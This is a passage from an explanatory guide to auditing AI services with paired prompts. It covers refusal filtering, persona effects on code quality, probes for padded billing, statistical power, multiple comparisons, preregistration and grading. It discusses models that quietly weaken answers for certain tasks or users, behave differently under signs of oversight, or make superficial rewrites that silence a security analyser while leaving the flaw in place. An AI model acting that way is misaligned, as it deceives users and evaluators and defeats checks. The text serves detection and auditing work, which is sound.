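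To avoid confounding the comparison, they then dropped refusals, including partial ones on ethical grounds, and answers that gave ethics about as much space as the medical advice or more. If either answer in a pair had to be dropped, they dropped both, so each model's two scores covered the same questions. They ran everything four times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

Models scored lower when the user seemed malicious, because their answers were shorter and made fewer points. A model might discuss four antidepressants with an apparent bank robber and six with a student worried about an exam. But the researchers found no consistent difference in accuracy when they extracted statements on which the two answers contradicted each other and had a strong model judge each one without seeing the rest of the answer. HealthBench tends to reward longer answers, so a lower score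 there doesn't necessarily mean the patient is worse off.

A second experiment, on literature reviews, gave a similar but less consistent result. For malicious users, models cited fewer papers and made fewer claims, but they didn't invent more papers or misreport them more often.

The researchers found no difference in quality on other tasks. They gave models multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, with the user posing as a terrorist or criminal, and resampled until the model complied. Accuracy fell only for two Llama 3.1 models, which broke the answer format more often for malicious users. When they followed the format, they were just as accurate, and other model families didn't have this problem.

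The researchers also asked three open-weight models to write code that trains a neural network or statistical model. The data and the measure of success were the same for both users, and the trained models performed equally well. This null result is weak evidence because the samples were small and the researchers describe the experiment as low-effort. A more thorough version would have been the most telling test, since leaving out optimisations makes a trained model worse even if the code is correct.

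An earlier version of the literature-review experiment had a confounder. The malicious user was writing something like a racist tweet, while the ordinary user was writing a professional report, and a model could reasonably give less detail for a tweet. The researchers fixed this by instructing the model that wrote the paraphrases to avoid such differences. The mistake is easy to make because the user asks for the same information in both versions and only the purpose differs.

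### What dropping refusals does to a comparison

The researchers excluded refusals because they were looking for quiet weakening, but the malicious wording causes many of the refusals. Excluding them selects answers based on something the treatment changed, so the remaining answers may not be representative.

Leaving out refused questions can hide part of the effect, as happens when a classifier blocks mostly the hardest prompts. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are routine and 20 are delicate, and a malicious wording lowers the score by 2 points on routine questions and 10 points on delicate ones whenever the model answers. If the model answers all 100, the average loss is 3.6 points. If it refuses 15 of the delicate questions, the average loss on the remaining 85 is only about 2.5 points.

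Excluding refusals can also create a false effect. Suppose a model names six drugs in half its answers and four in the other half, regardless of who asks. A malicious wording turns half of the six-drug answers into refusals and changes nothing else. Of 100 malicious prompts, 25 then get six drugs, 50 get four and 25 get a refusal. After exclusion, the average malicious answer names 4.7 drugs and the average ordinary answer names 5. The model seems to be withholding information, although it would have given every remaining answer to anybody. Dropping both members of a pair doesn't solve this, because the number of drugs in the ordinary answer is a separate random draw.

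The result in this example matches the HealthBench finding of shorter answers with no loss of accuracy. However, two of the researchers' checks make the example an unlikely explanation for their own data. They got similar results from open-weight models that other people had modified not to refuse, where the rule had little to exclude. They also got similar results after removing every answer that raised any ethical concern, although the statistical evidence was weaker for the models that lost the most answers.

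Errors in classifying refusals are another risk. *RAW* (2026), a method for measuring how people react to refusals, notes that an answer that declines one thing and helps with another is hard to label. It calculates how much mislabelling would reverse each of its results, and a tester of paired prompts can do something similar. If ordinary answers average 50 points and malicious ones 48, undetected refusals would explain the whole gap if they made up 4% of the malicious answers and scored zero, or 8% and scored half as well as a normal answer.

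Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show how much data can be lost by filtering out refusals. They asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, some American and some North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused, on 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. In a second set of prompts, on decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60. Dropping those refusals left 2 answers about North Koreans and 27 about Americans, so the audit would have missed most of the unequal treatment. The original filter also missed 20 refusals because the model used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without a correction, the second set's ratio of North Korean to American refusals would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

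Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each condition next to the quality of the completed answers, with a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer and then help. These answers need their own category because hedging and refusing don't always go together. In their first set, the models opened with a disclaimer more often when the person was American.

A tester can also report how far the excluded pairs could change the result. In the example with 100 questions, each scored from 0 to 100, 15 pairs are missing and the other 85 show an average loss of 2.5 points. If the missing pairs all differed by the full 100 points in either direction, the overall result could range from a 13-point gain to a 17-point loss. With only 2 pairs missing, the loss would be between about 0.5 and 4.5 points. These limits are very cautious, and a tester who uses them can confirm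 a small effect only if few pairs are excluded.

### User personas and code

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model writes worse code for some programmers than for others. The study used 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming challenges with hidden tests. In 18 conditions, the prompt described the developer by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and experience. A nineteenth, neutral condition omitted the description.

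Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems in the neutral condition and 66.0% on average with a persona. It did worse with all 18 personas than in the neutral condition, but only one difference, 3.6 points for an Indian non-binary junior developer, was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 36.7% in the neutral condition and 3.4 to 5.7 points more with each persona. All 18 gains were significant.

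Neither result shows that the model responds to who the user is, because the study had no control prompt with irrelevant added text. Every persona prompt contained text that the neutral prompt lacked, and a sentence about the developer's favourite editor might have had the same effect. The researchers had also tried five ways of presenting the persona and chosen the one that affected the answers most visibly, for example by producing greetings in Spanish. That made an effect easier to find, but the results may not carry over to other ways of mentioning a user's background. They also sent each prompt only once, and all 18 comparisons for a model share the same neutral run. If Gemini scored unusually well in that run by chance, every persona would look worse in comparison.

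Unfinished answers explain much of GPT-OSS's gain from personas. The model often ran out of tokens while reasoning, leaving 3,928 of its 20,045 answers unfinished. The neutral condition had 275 unfinished answers, and each persona had between 177 and 228. The published scores match a count over all 1,055 problems, so unfinished answers counted as failures. Among finished answers only, the neutral condition solved about 387 of 780 problems, or 49.6%, and the personas averaged about 51.0%. This reduces the gain from 4.5 points to 1.4.

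The smaller figure may understate the personas' gain. Three quarters of the missing answers were to hard problems, and the neutral condition lost more answers, so the problems it was scored on were probably easier, which would raise its score. Reporting both figures shows that, whatever the cause, the personas mostly changed how often the model finished, and only slightly changed how well it did when it finished.

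### Testing a service with a probe

A pair can also test how a service responds to a known change. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to look for providers that secretly lengthen answers to charge for more tokens. A long answer alone isn't proof, because the user doesn't know how long it would have been without interference. But when Chen and colleagues secretly lengthened the output of four open-weight models, a second attempt to lengthen it added much less than the first.

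They therefore sent each of 20 questions twice, once as it was and once with a request for a longer answer. A question got two points if the request failed to lengthen the answer, one point if it added no more than about 60%, and none otherwise. The audit flagged a service if its three highest-scoring questions totalled at least three points. The researchers sent the 40 prompts separately and in random order. A provider that recognised the added request and behaved honestly only on that copy would shorten its answer and so look more suspicious.

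Pairing also protected the audit from other differences between services. When the researchers added a harmless system prompt telling the model to be helpful, their method wrongly flagged honest services 1.8% of the time on average. A method that compared answers with those of a trusted copy of the model wrongly flagged them 37% of the time. The system prompt affected both answers in a pair, so most of its effect cancelled out.

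The audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services that claimed to offer OpenAI models. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't prove that any provider intended to inflate its bills, and there are reasons to doubt that the answers were inflated at all. None of the four services offering GPT-4o mini got a single point, while 7 of the other 11 were flagged, mostly for models in the GPT-5.4 family. Some newer models may respond less to a request for length. Chen and colleagues also set their thresholds on open-weight models with random sampling switched off. On a live service, sampling alone can make the second answer shorter, and two unusual questions out of 20 are enough for a flag. Running the audit through OpenAI's own API would have helped to separate the model's behavior from the reseller's.

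### Varying one kind of trigger at a time

So far the tester has suspected one particular feature. Ferrara proposes a broader search, called trigger-axis-aware differential probing, in which the tester keeps the task fixed and varies the prompt along five axes. Each axis is a kind of cue that might change the model's behaviour.

| Axis | What might trigger the change | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
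| Prompt pattern | Wording or layout | The same question with and without benchmark-style numbering |
| Metadata | Signals outside the message, such as the endpoint or system prompt | The same question through two endpoints |
| Actor identity | Who seems to be asking | A student and a safety researcher |
| Distribution fingerprint | Resemblance to test data | A published benchmark question and a fresh rewrite of it |
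| Oversight signature | Signs of monitoring or assessment | With and without a note that an evaluator will read the answer |

The result is five numbers, each measuring the size of the change on one axis. All five should be small and roughly equal if the model has no hidden trigger. If it has one, the change should be large on one axis and near the normal level on the others, so the tester knows where to look. The method needs only ordinary access to the model, so an outside auditor could use it.

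Ferrara presents the method as a research agenda, without empirical validation, and names two limits. The method would miss a trigger outside the five axes, and a large change on one axis shows what the behaviour depends on but not how the model or service produces it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's answers change more when more of the prompt changes, so a long note about an evaluator could produce a larger measured difference than a small change in layout, even if neither is a trigger. Each axis would therefore need its own placebo of matching size. Varying one axis at a time would also miss a trigger that needs two cues together, such as a restricted subject and an unverified account.

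### When the task itself is the trigger

The five axes leave out the task because the method holds it fixed. But Fable 5's silent safeguards were supposed to respond to the task itself, and changing the task also changes its difficulty.

One partial remedy is to use a problem that occurs in both fields. For example, both weather simulation and language model training involve splitting a large array across several machines and resuming after a crash. The tester can request the same function in both prompts and change only its stated purpose. The coding experiment with malicious users used this design, as did the security company CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek R1, which varied the organisation the code was for. The design detects a service that responds to the stated purpose, but misses one that recognises the code regardless of its comments. It also covers only the work that the two fields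 share, which may not be what a safeguard targets.

A tester can also disguise the suspect task by renaming variables and removing terms that would identify the subject. If a classifier was lowering the quality of the answers, the disguise might restore it. But meaningless names also make a script harder to understand, so the tester should disguise some unsuspected code in the same way. Suppose the disguise lowers the success rate on weather code, where nobody suspects a safeguard, from 70% to 65%, but raises it on language model code, where someone does, from 60% to 66%. The two changes differ by 11 points. This is again a difference in differences, with the disguise in place of a reference model, and it assumes that the disguise would make both kinds of code equally hard to read. If the success rate doesn't recover, the classifier may still have recognized the task.

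The tester can also keep the task the same and mention the suspected subject only in an attached file, since some classifiers read those too. For example, both prompts could ask the model to find a bug in the same weather script, with one attaching a project description that mentions a pretraining run and the other a description of the same length about hospital records. If the answers are worse with the first attachment, and two harmless attachments produce no such gap, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason. Finding no gap would tell the tester less, because a good classifier might correctly decide that the request has nothing to do with training language models.

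## Separating an effect from chance

Even when two sets of prompts are perfectly matched, a model will rarely score exactly the same on both. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 coding tasks in two versions, one for a weather project and one for a language model project, and the model solves 70 of the first and 65 of the second. Chance could easily produce that gap. To rule chance out, the tester has to know how much the scores would vary if the model were equally good at both versions, and that variation has several sources.

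### Sources of variation

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the term prediction noise for the variation that sampling causes, and measures it by sending each prompt several times. After five runs of a test, it is better to calculate the variance of the answers to each task and average over the tasks than to look at the spread of the five totals, because five totals are too few to estimate that spread reliably. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of the estimate based on totals was about 500 times that of the estimate based on individual tasks.

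Setting the temperature to zero, so that the service always picks the most likely token, does not remove this noise. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending an open-weight model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers varied because computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks. After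 the company rewrote the software so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 answers matched.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the same kind of variation in token probabilities. It was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it matters most where the next token is uncertain. An outside auditor can't see server load, but repeating each prompt captures this variation along with other variation between runs.

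Some services no longer let users set the temperature. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a guide to software that connects to many providers, lists temperature among the settings that Fable 5 doesn't support. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a request to Claude Sonnet 5 that sets the temperature succeeds, but the setting has no effect. A tester who set it to zero might wrongly believe that sampling was off.

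Temperature zero is a poor choice even where it removes random variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide by a researcher at Anthropic, considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1. The model's average score is 67% with normal sampling but 75% at temperature zero, because it then always answers correctly when its chance of being right is above half. Temperature zero can also hide a task effect. If a safeguard lowered the chance of a right answer from 90% to 60%, the right answer would still be the most likely one, and a test at temperature zero would show no loss.

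Wording is another source of variation, and more tasks don't reduce it. A simplified version of a formula from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks ÷ number of tasks) + (variance between wordings ÷ number of wordings)

Suppose that changing how a prompt mentions a language model project moves the average score by about 1.5 points, and that the same is true for a weather project. If the tester uses one wording for each, the measured gap between the two will typically be off by about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), even with a million tasks. With five wordings for each, the typical error falls to about 0.9 points. In Messing's simulations, error bars that ignored wording and similar choices became less trustworthy as the number of tasks grew, because they kept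 shrinking while the real error did not.

A tester can measure the effect of wording by running several wordings on the same tasks and comparing the averages. The size of the effect varies widely. Messing tried four versions of the instructions on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and got scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, but also cites a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points.

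The choice of tasks can also add uncertainty. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If the tester's claim concerns only the 100 tasks in the test, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. But a claim that a service is worse at "code for training language models" also covers tasks outside the test, and a different 100 tasks might have given a different gap. The tester can estimate this uncertainty from how much the gap varies between tasks. In one method, the bootstrap, a computer draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap, and does this thousands of times.

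Scores from small groups of answers vary more than scores from large ones. If a model's true success rate is 70%, the standard error (the typical size of the error in a score) is about 9 percentage points with 25 answers and about 2 with 400. A tester who ranks 30 task types by score will tend to find the smallest groups at both the top and the bottom. The tester can avoid this by collecting the same number of answers for each task type, or can judge each score against the spread expected for a group of its size.

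### Why repeats are not independent

If a tester sends 50 different tasks 20 times each, the 1,000 answers carry less information than answers to 1,000 different tasks would. The model will fail a hard task most of the 20 times, and the last few failures add little to what the first few showed.

If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct figure is 4.3 points, the same as for about 136 answers to different tasks, so the error bars would be almost three times too narrow.

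The remedy is to cluster the standard errors by task. For every pair of answers to the same task, Miller multiplies the two answers' differences from the overall average. Miller then divides the sum of these products by the square of the number of answers and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average. If answers to the same task tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out. When every task has the same number of repeats, averaging the repeats for each task and treating each average as one observation gives nearly the same result.

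Tasks can also be related to each other. Miller clustered the standard error by passage for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and it roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A test with five bugs in each of 40 scripts should be clustered by script.

Paired prompts remove much of the problem, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the task's difficulty. The effect itself can still vary from task to task. Suppose the tester sends ten tasks 100 times in each version. The two versions do equally well on nine of them, and the language model version does 50 points worse on the tenth, so the average gap is 5 points. If the tester treats all the answers as independent, the standard error is about 2 points and the gap looks significant. If the tester calculates it from the ten gaps instead, the standard error is 5 points and the gap is not significant. The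 drop on the tenth task is real, since chance could not produce a 50-point gap over 100 repeats, and it deserves a closer look, but one task in ten is weak evidence about the whole type.

### How many answers a test needs

Before sending anything, the tester should choose the smallest gap worth finding and calculate how many answers it would take to find it. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap of that size if the gap exists. By convention, testers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If the two conditions use different tasks, the number of answers needed in each is

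n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. To detect a fall from 70% to 65%, the tester needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 answers per condition. Because the gap is squared, smaller effects quickly become expensive. A fall from 70% to 67.5% takes about 5,400.

With paired prompts, only the pairs that disagree, where one version succeeds and the other fails, tell the tester anything about the gap. If d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the gap,

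n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

If 15% of pairs disagree, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 460 pairs, or 920 answers instead of 2,740. If a third disagree, it takes about 1,040 pairs. If the two answers in a pair are no more alike than answers to unrelated tasks, 44% disagree and the formula gives 1,370 again. The tester can estimate d in a small pilot by sending each prompt twice. Paraphrasing Yang and colleagues' medical questions changed 14.1% of the answers, so 15% is plausible for exam questions. A model's success on long coding tasks probably varies more.

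Repeats help when most of the disagreement comes from sampling. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the tester ignores the pairing, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers per problem lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Task difficulty should be even more similar for two versions of a prompt on the same model than for two models, so repeats are especially worthwhile when comparing prompts.

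For a paired test with repeats, Miller replaces d − δ² with ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B, where ω² is the variation in the true gap between tasks, σ_A² and σ_B² are the sampling noise in each condition, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per task. More repeats shrink only the noise terms. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, going from one answer per task to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The paper reports 13.2 and 7.5 because it uses 1/9 for ω², where its own assumptions give 1/12. With unlimited repeats, the smallest detectable gap would still be 5.7 points, and only more tasks could lower it.

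A difference in differences needs roughly twice as many answers per cell as the unpaired test, because it adds up the errors of four scores instead of two. Detecting a 5-point effect at success rates around 70% takes about 2,700 answers in each of the four cells, or nearly 11,000 in all. In the earlier example, the model scored 80% on tax questions and 60% on questions about training language models, while the reference model scored 75% and 65%. If each score came from 100 answers, the 10-point difference in differences has a standard error of 9 points and a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 28. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 640 answers per cell.

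The tester can recover some of this by giving both models the same questions. Wang found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on shared questions is about equal to the variance of one model's score alone. That is half the variance separate questions would give, so the number of questions needed of each type falls back to about the unpaired figure. The finding comes from tests with right-or-wrong answers and models of similar ability, and may not hold elsewhere.

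A test that is too small can miss a real gap or exaggerate it. With 100 pairs, of which 15% disagree, the chance of detecting a real 5-point gap is only about 25%, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that no gap exists. The observed gap has to reach about 7.5 points to be significant, so any significant result will overstate the true 5-point gap by at least half.

### Randomization tests

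The formulas above rely on approximations that hold for large samples. A randomization test instead simulates chance. If the change to the prompt makes no difference, the labels "language model" and "weather" within each pair of answers are arbitrary. The tester therefore swaps the labels at random in about half the pairs, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that tries every combination of swaps for 12 tasks or fewer and a random sample of them for more.

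With right-or-wrong answers, swapping the labels doesn't change the pairs that agree, so the test amounts to tossing a coin for each pair that disagrees. This version is called McNemar's test. Suppose 15 of 100 pairs disagree, and the language model version loses 10 of them and wins 5. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 30% of the time, so the 5-point gap from the start of this section is weak evidence. With 460 pairs and the same proportions, the split is 46 to 23, and a fair coin gives one at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

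If the tester sent each prompt several times, the shuffle has to swap all the repeats for a task together. Swapping individual answers would treat them as independent and bring back the error that clustering is meant to prevent.

The method is less reliable for comparing two task types, because a tester can randomize which version of a prompt to send first but not whether a question is about tax or about training a language model. Shuffling the task labels shows whether the gap between the two types is larger than a random division of the questions would produce, but differences in difficulty can cause such a gap.

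### Testing many task types

An auditor who doesn't know which subject a safeguard might target will probably test several. If the auditor tests 20 task types at a 5% significance threshold and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

There are two common corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of making any false claim. The tester sorts the p-values of L tests from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5% divided by L, the next with 5% divided by L − 1, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. It compares the p-value at rank r with q × r ÷ L, where q is the rate the tester will accept, finds the highest rank that passes, and reports everything up to it. For ten task types, of which the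 table lists the six with the smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit (5%) | Benjamini–Hochberg limit (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.0063 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.0071 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.0100 | 0.06 |

Two task types differ significantly under Holm's method and five under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first pass that selects task types for another round of testing. Holm's method is better for a public accusation against a company, where one false claim could do real damage.

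The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published MMLU scores for nine models, a total of 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three had a corrected p-value of 0.065 and would have passed an uncorrected test. MMLU has 14,042 questions, far more than most outside auditors will send. However, the analysis had only the total scores, and a paired test on the individual answers might have found fewer doubtful gaps.

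### The Los Alamos audit

In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model writes different code when the prompt assigns it an irrelevant identity. They used both a shuffle and a correction for many comparisons. They collected 30.73 million Python programs from seven open-weight models, using 542 programming problems from two sets. The identities covered 20 gender labels, 112 countries and 234 occupations. For each program, the researchers recorded whether it passed the tests and calculated its CodeBLEU score, which measures how closely the program resembles a reference solution, not how good the code is.

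They analysed each combination of model and problem set separately, which gave 14 cells. Within each cell, they subtracted each problem's average score from its individual scores, so that hard and easy problems counted alike. They then averaged the results for each occupation. The observed spread is the standard deviation of those averages.

Some spread would appear even if occupation made no difference. To find out how much, the researchers shuffled the results 1,000 times among the programs written for the same problem. This kept the problems and the number of programs per occupation the same and broke only the link between occupation and result. They reported the ratio of the observed spread to the shuffled spread, and the excess:

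excess = √(observed² − shuffled²), or zero if the shuffled spread is larger

The formula subtracts squares because the variances of independent sources of variation add. For example, an observed spread of 0.5 points and a shuffled spread of 0.4 would give a ratio of 1.25 and an excess of 0.3.

When compared with the shuffle, the spread across occupations was larger than the spread across countries, even though country had the largest raw spread in CodeBLEU in 12 of the 14 cells. There were fewer programs per country, so the country averages were noisier. Country's median ratio was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Occupation's was 1.29, and its ratio was higher than country's in every cell.

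The researchers tested seven models on two problem sets with three kinds of identity, which gave 42 tests of CodeBLEU and 42 of pass rates. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each group of 42. For CodeBLEU, occupation remained significant in 10 combinations of model and problem set, and country in 2. The effect of occupation was consistent but tiny, with a median excess of 0.141 points. In the six combinations with complete data and high pass rates, the effect also appeared in other measures of the code's form, such as its length, where the excess was about a fifth of a line. With 30 million programs, even differences this small can be significant, so the size of an effect matters more here than its p-value.

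Occupation had no stable effect on correctness. Its effect on pass rates was statistically significant in 6 of the 14 cells, all from three models, and in none of the six cells with complete data and high pass rates. The occupations that scored badly also changed from cell to cell, and the typical correlation between two cells' rankings of occupations was 0.001. A tester who ran one cell and reported its worst-scoring occupation would have reported a result that didn't hold in the next cell.

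Gender was significant for CodeBLEU in 7 cells, but regrouping the same programs by the noun in the persona, ignoring gender, still gave 6 significant cells. The models may have been reacting to the nouns rather than to gender, and shuffling cannot rule this out.

The researchers note as a limitation that they sent each exact prompt only once. Their shuffle tests whether identities are interchangeable within a problem, but they can't tell how much a program would have changed if the model had answered the same prompt again. They conclude that a causal test would have to combine every identity with every paraphrase and repeat each prompt. A tester looking for a task effect could use that design with 40 project descriptions in place of the occupations. The test would need far fewer than 30 million programs, because a loss of quality that matters to users is much larger than a fifth of a line.

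### Decoys and the JANUS procedure

So far, the tester has decided in advance how to divide the tasks into types, but sometimes the tester has only a list of failures and wants to know what they have in common. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called JANUS. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and calculates how much the error rate differs between tasks with and without each one. If the list is long, the largest difference will look impressive even if all the differences are due to chance.

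JANUS therefore splits the tasks in two. On the first half, the discovery set, it creates decoys by taking a real property and shuffling its yes and no labels among the tasks. A decoy can't have any real connection with the errors, so the decoys show how large a difference chance produces. JANUS then finds the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is 10% or less. With L real properties and K decoys, that estimate is

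(L ÷ K) × decoys above the threshold ÷ real properties above the threshold

If 8 of 41 properties and 2 of 100 decoys pass, the estimate is 0.41 × 2 ÷ 8, or about 10%. JANUS then tests the properties that passed on the second half of the tasks, the holdout set. It reports a property only if the difference there has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. They deliberately made some questions hard by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS reported six properties, five of which involved the multiple lookups. It reported none on samples from two public benchmarks.

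The Benjamini–Hochberg correction did as well as JANUS on the real data and better on simulated data. At a 10% false discovery rate, it selected the same six properties as JANUS and, like JANUS, none on the benchmarks. To count false alarms, the researchers shuffled the errors among the tasks 50,000 times, so that any finding had to be false. In the setup for LongBench v2, one of the two benchmarks, JANUS reported at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. JANUS was also worse in the other two setups, by smaller margins.

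Much of this is due to the number of decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a property with a larger difference than every decoy gets an estimated false share of zero. But if all 141 differences are independent and due to chance, the largest belongs to a real property rather than a decoy 29% of the time (41/141). This is close to the 23% of runs in which JANUS selected something on the discovery set. With 1,000 decoys, the share of runs with a false report after the holdout check fell from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above the standard method's 1.4%.

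JANUS also misses most real effects of moderate size. In simulations with one real property that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, it reported that property in fewer than 10% of runs. Its detection rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points in two of the setups and 46 in the third. This is partly because the samples are small, at 115 to 160 tasks, and partly because the 10-point minimum rejects most smaller effects however many tasks there are. A silent safeguard that raised the failure rate from 30% to 45% would probably go unreported.

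Still, the holdout check is worth copying. In another run on LongBench v2, 20 of the 34 properties differed by at least 10 points on the discovery set. The one property that passed the comparison with decoys differed by 36 points there but by 5 on the holdout set. A tester can combine this check with the standard correction and skip the decoys. Any property found this way may only indicate harder tasks, as the long lookups did, so the tester would need a reference model to look for a task effect.

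### Registering the test in advance

All these calculations assume that the tester would have run the same analysis whatever the answers had been. Even a tester who chooses the success criterion in advance could try several wordings or subjects and report only the one with the largest gap. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data, in which 31% of the hypotheses tested led to a wrong conclusion under some choice of model and prompt. A dishonest analyst could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects by choosing those settings deliberately. An honest tester who keeps adjusting the analysis until it "works" can reach similarly misleading conclusions.

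A tester can prevent this by preregistering the test, which means writing down and dating the plan before collecting the data. The plan should state the hypothesis with its direction and the smallest gap that matters, for instance that the service's solve rate is at least 5 percentage points lower when the project is a language model. It should also define each task type by a rule that someone else could apply. Otherwise the tester may notice that the failures involve splitting work across machines and decide afterwards that "distributed training" was the type under test. Repantis and colleagues set the same condition for JANUS, whose properties must be fixed before anyone looks at the discovery errors. Ideas can come from a pilot as long as the pilot's answers stay out of the final test.

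The plan also needs a stopping rule, because checking the results after every batch and stopping once the gap becomes significant raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, that chance is 14% for five equally spaced checks and 19% for ten. The simplest rule is to fix the number of answers using the sample-size formula and analyse them once. If the answers are expensive, the plan can allow five checks with a threshold of about 1.6% at each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

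Publishing the plan before the test would let the company adjust the service in response. The tester can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. The tester then releases the plan with the results, so anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

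## Grading the answers

A randomization test can show that the gap between two sets of grades is too large to be due to chance, but it does not check the grades themselves. The tester also has to show that the grader treats both conditions alike, which is harder for some kinds of grader than others.

### Tests, analysers, experts and judges

Executable tests run the model's code on inputs with known correct outputs. The tests don't use the prompt, so they can't favour a condition. But they check only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass every functional test and still let an attacker read its database.

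Tests that attack the program can also mislead. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks that comes with real exploits. The tasks require the server to accept connections from other machines, a setting that security tools flag as risky. Models that received this warning removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. The exploits could then no longer reach the server, so the rate of successful attacks fell even though the code was no safer. In a comparison of prompts, one that only produced more broken programs could therefore appear to produce more secure ones. Graders can avoid this error by counting a program as good only if it works and resists the attacks.

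Static analysis searches the source code for dangerous patterns without running it. It takes little compute, gives the same result on the same code every time, and covers parts of a program that no test reaches. But many flaws have no recognisable pattern. Lunghi and colleagues found that two common analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure on SecEvalPlus, another benchmark. They chose that benchmark partly because analysers rarely raise alerts on it, so the figure is unusually low. Still, according to *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), even several analysers together can miss a substantial number of flaws.

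A model can also silence an analyser's alert with a superficial rewrite that leaves the exploitable behaviour in place, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns. On a third benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues found that methods using an analyser's feedback significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the security gain measured by a separate grader was significant in only 2.

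Experts can consider context, and they can grade both legal memos and programs. They are slow, and they disagree with one another, which is why *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) says that manual review requires reliability checks. They also tend to miss problems they aren't looking for. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), reviewers labelled programs only for the weakness that each task targeted, so a program with a different flaw could pass.

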